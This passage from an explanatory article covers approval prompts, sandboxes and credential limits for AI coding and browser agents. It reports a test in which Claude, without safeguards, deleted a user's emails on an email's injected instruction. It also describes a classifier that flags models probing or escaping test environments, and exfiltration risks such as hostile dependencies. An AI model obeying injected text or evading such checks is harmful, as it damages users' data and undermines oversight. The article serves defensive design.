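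That case shows the limits of restoring a machine, because the package would have stayed on PyPI, and removing it there would not have uninstalled it from computers that already had it. It isn't an example of harm through permitted access, since the network boundary was missing.

### Holding back what leaves the machine or can't be undone

With snapshots to undo damage inside the workspace, a server could ask for approval only when an operation would affect the outside world or destroy something permanently. If 2 percent of commands did either, the developer with eight tasks would get about six prompts an hour instead of 320, which leaves enough time to read each one.

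According to *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* (2025), Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome takes this approach, asking for confirmation before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. In a test without safeguards, Claude received an email with instructions to delete the user's messages for "mailbox hygiene" and did so without asking. Deletion should therefore require confirmation too, unless the mail service keeps deleted messages long enough for the user to restore them.

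It is hard to decide which operations to hold back. Even reading a web page can do harm, because the request reveals information to the site's owner and an attacker may be able to use it to send out private data. A push to a side branch may be hard to reverse, because in some projects it starts a build that deploys the code to customers. Whoever writes the rules has to know what other systems do with the agent's output.

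Harmful operations are harder to catch in a shell, because one script can contain hundreds of operations and the server may recognize none of them. The sandbox can help by blocking all outbound connections from shell commands except those that only download known packages. To publish or send anything, the agent must then use a separate tool that runs outside the sandbox and requests approval before obtaining a short-lived credential. A command hidden in a test script can't bypass approval, because it has neither the connection nor the credential it would need.

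NVIDIA recommends that companies prohibit some operations outright, with no way for users to override the ban. It also advises against saving approvals for operations that break the isolation rules. Users then see more prompts, so this is practical only if the sandbox already allows nearly everything the job needs.

On an unattended server, an operation held for approval has to wait or fail. A nightly job could prepare a release and leave it for somebody to publish in the morning, which delays the release by a few hours but keeps the rest of the work automatic. A job that answers customers' messages can't wait that long, so its operator could let an automated reviewer decide or limit the agent to replies within existing conversations.

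Automated checks can also stop operations without a person, but only those they are designed to detect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags attempts by models to aggressively probe or escape a test environment, as well as cases where they unexpectedly obtain internet access. It blocks the flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Based on that description, it would probably not have flagged the police form, because the model already had internet access and was using it for its assigned job.

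With these measures, the `payroll` developer would see few approval prompts. The server could take a snapshot before each task, give the task a token for one branch, and ask for approval only before a release. The developer would still have to check the package's contents as well as the command that publishes it. If a hostile dependency had changed those contents during the build, the prompt would still show the correct name, version and destination, and approving it would publish the harmful code.
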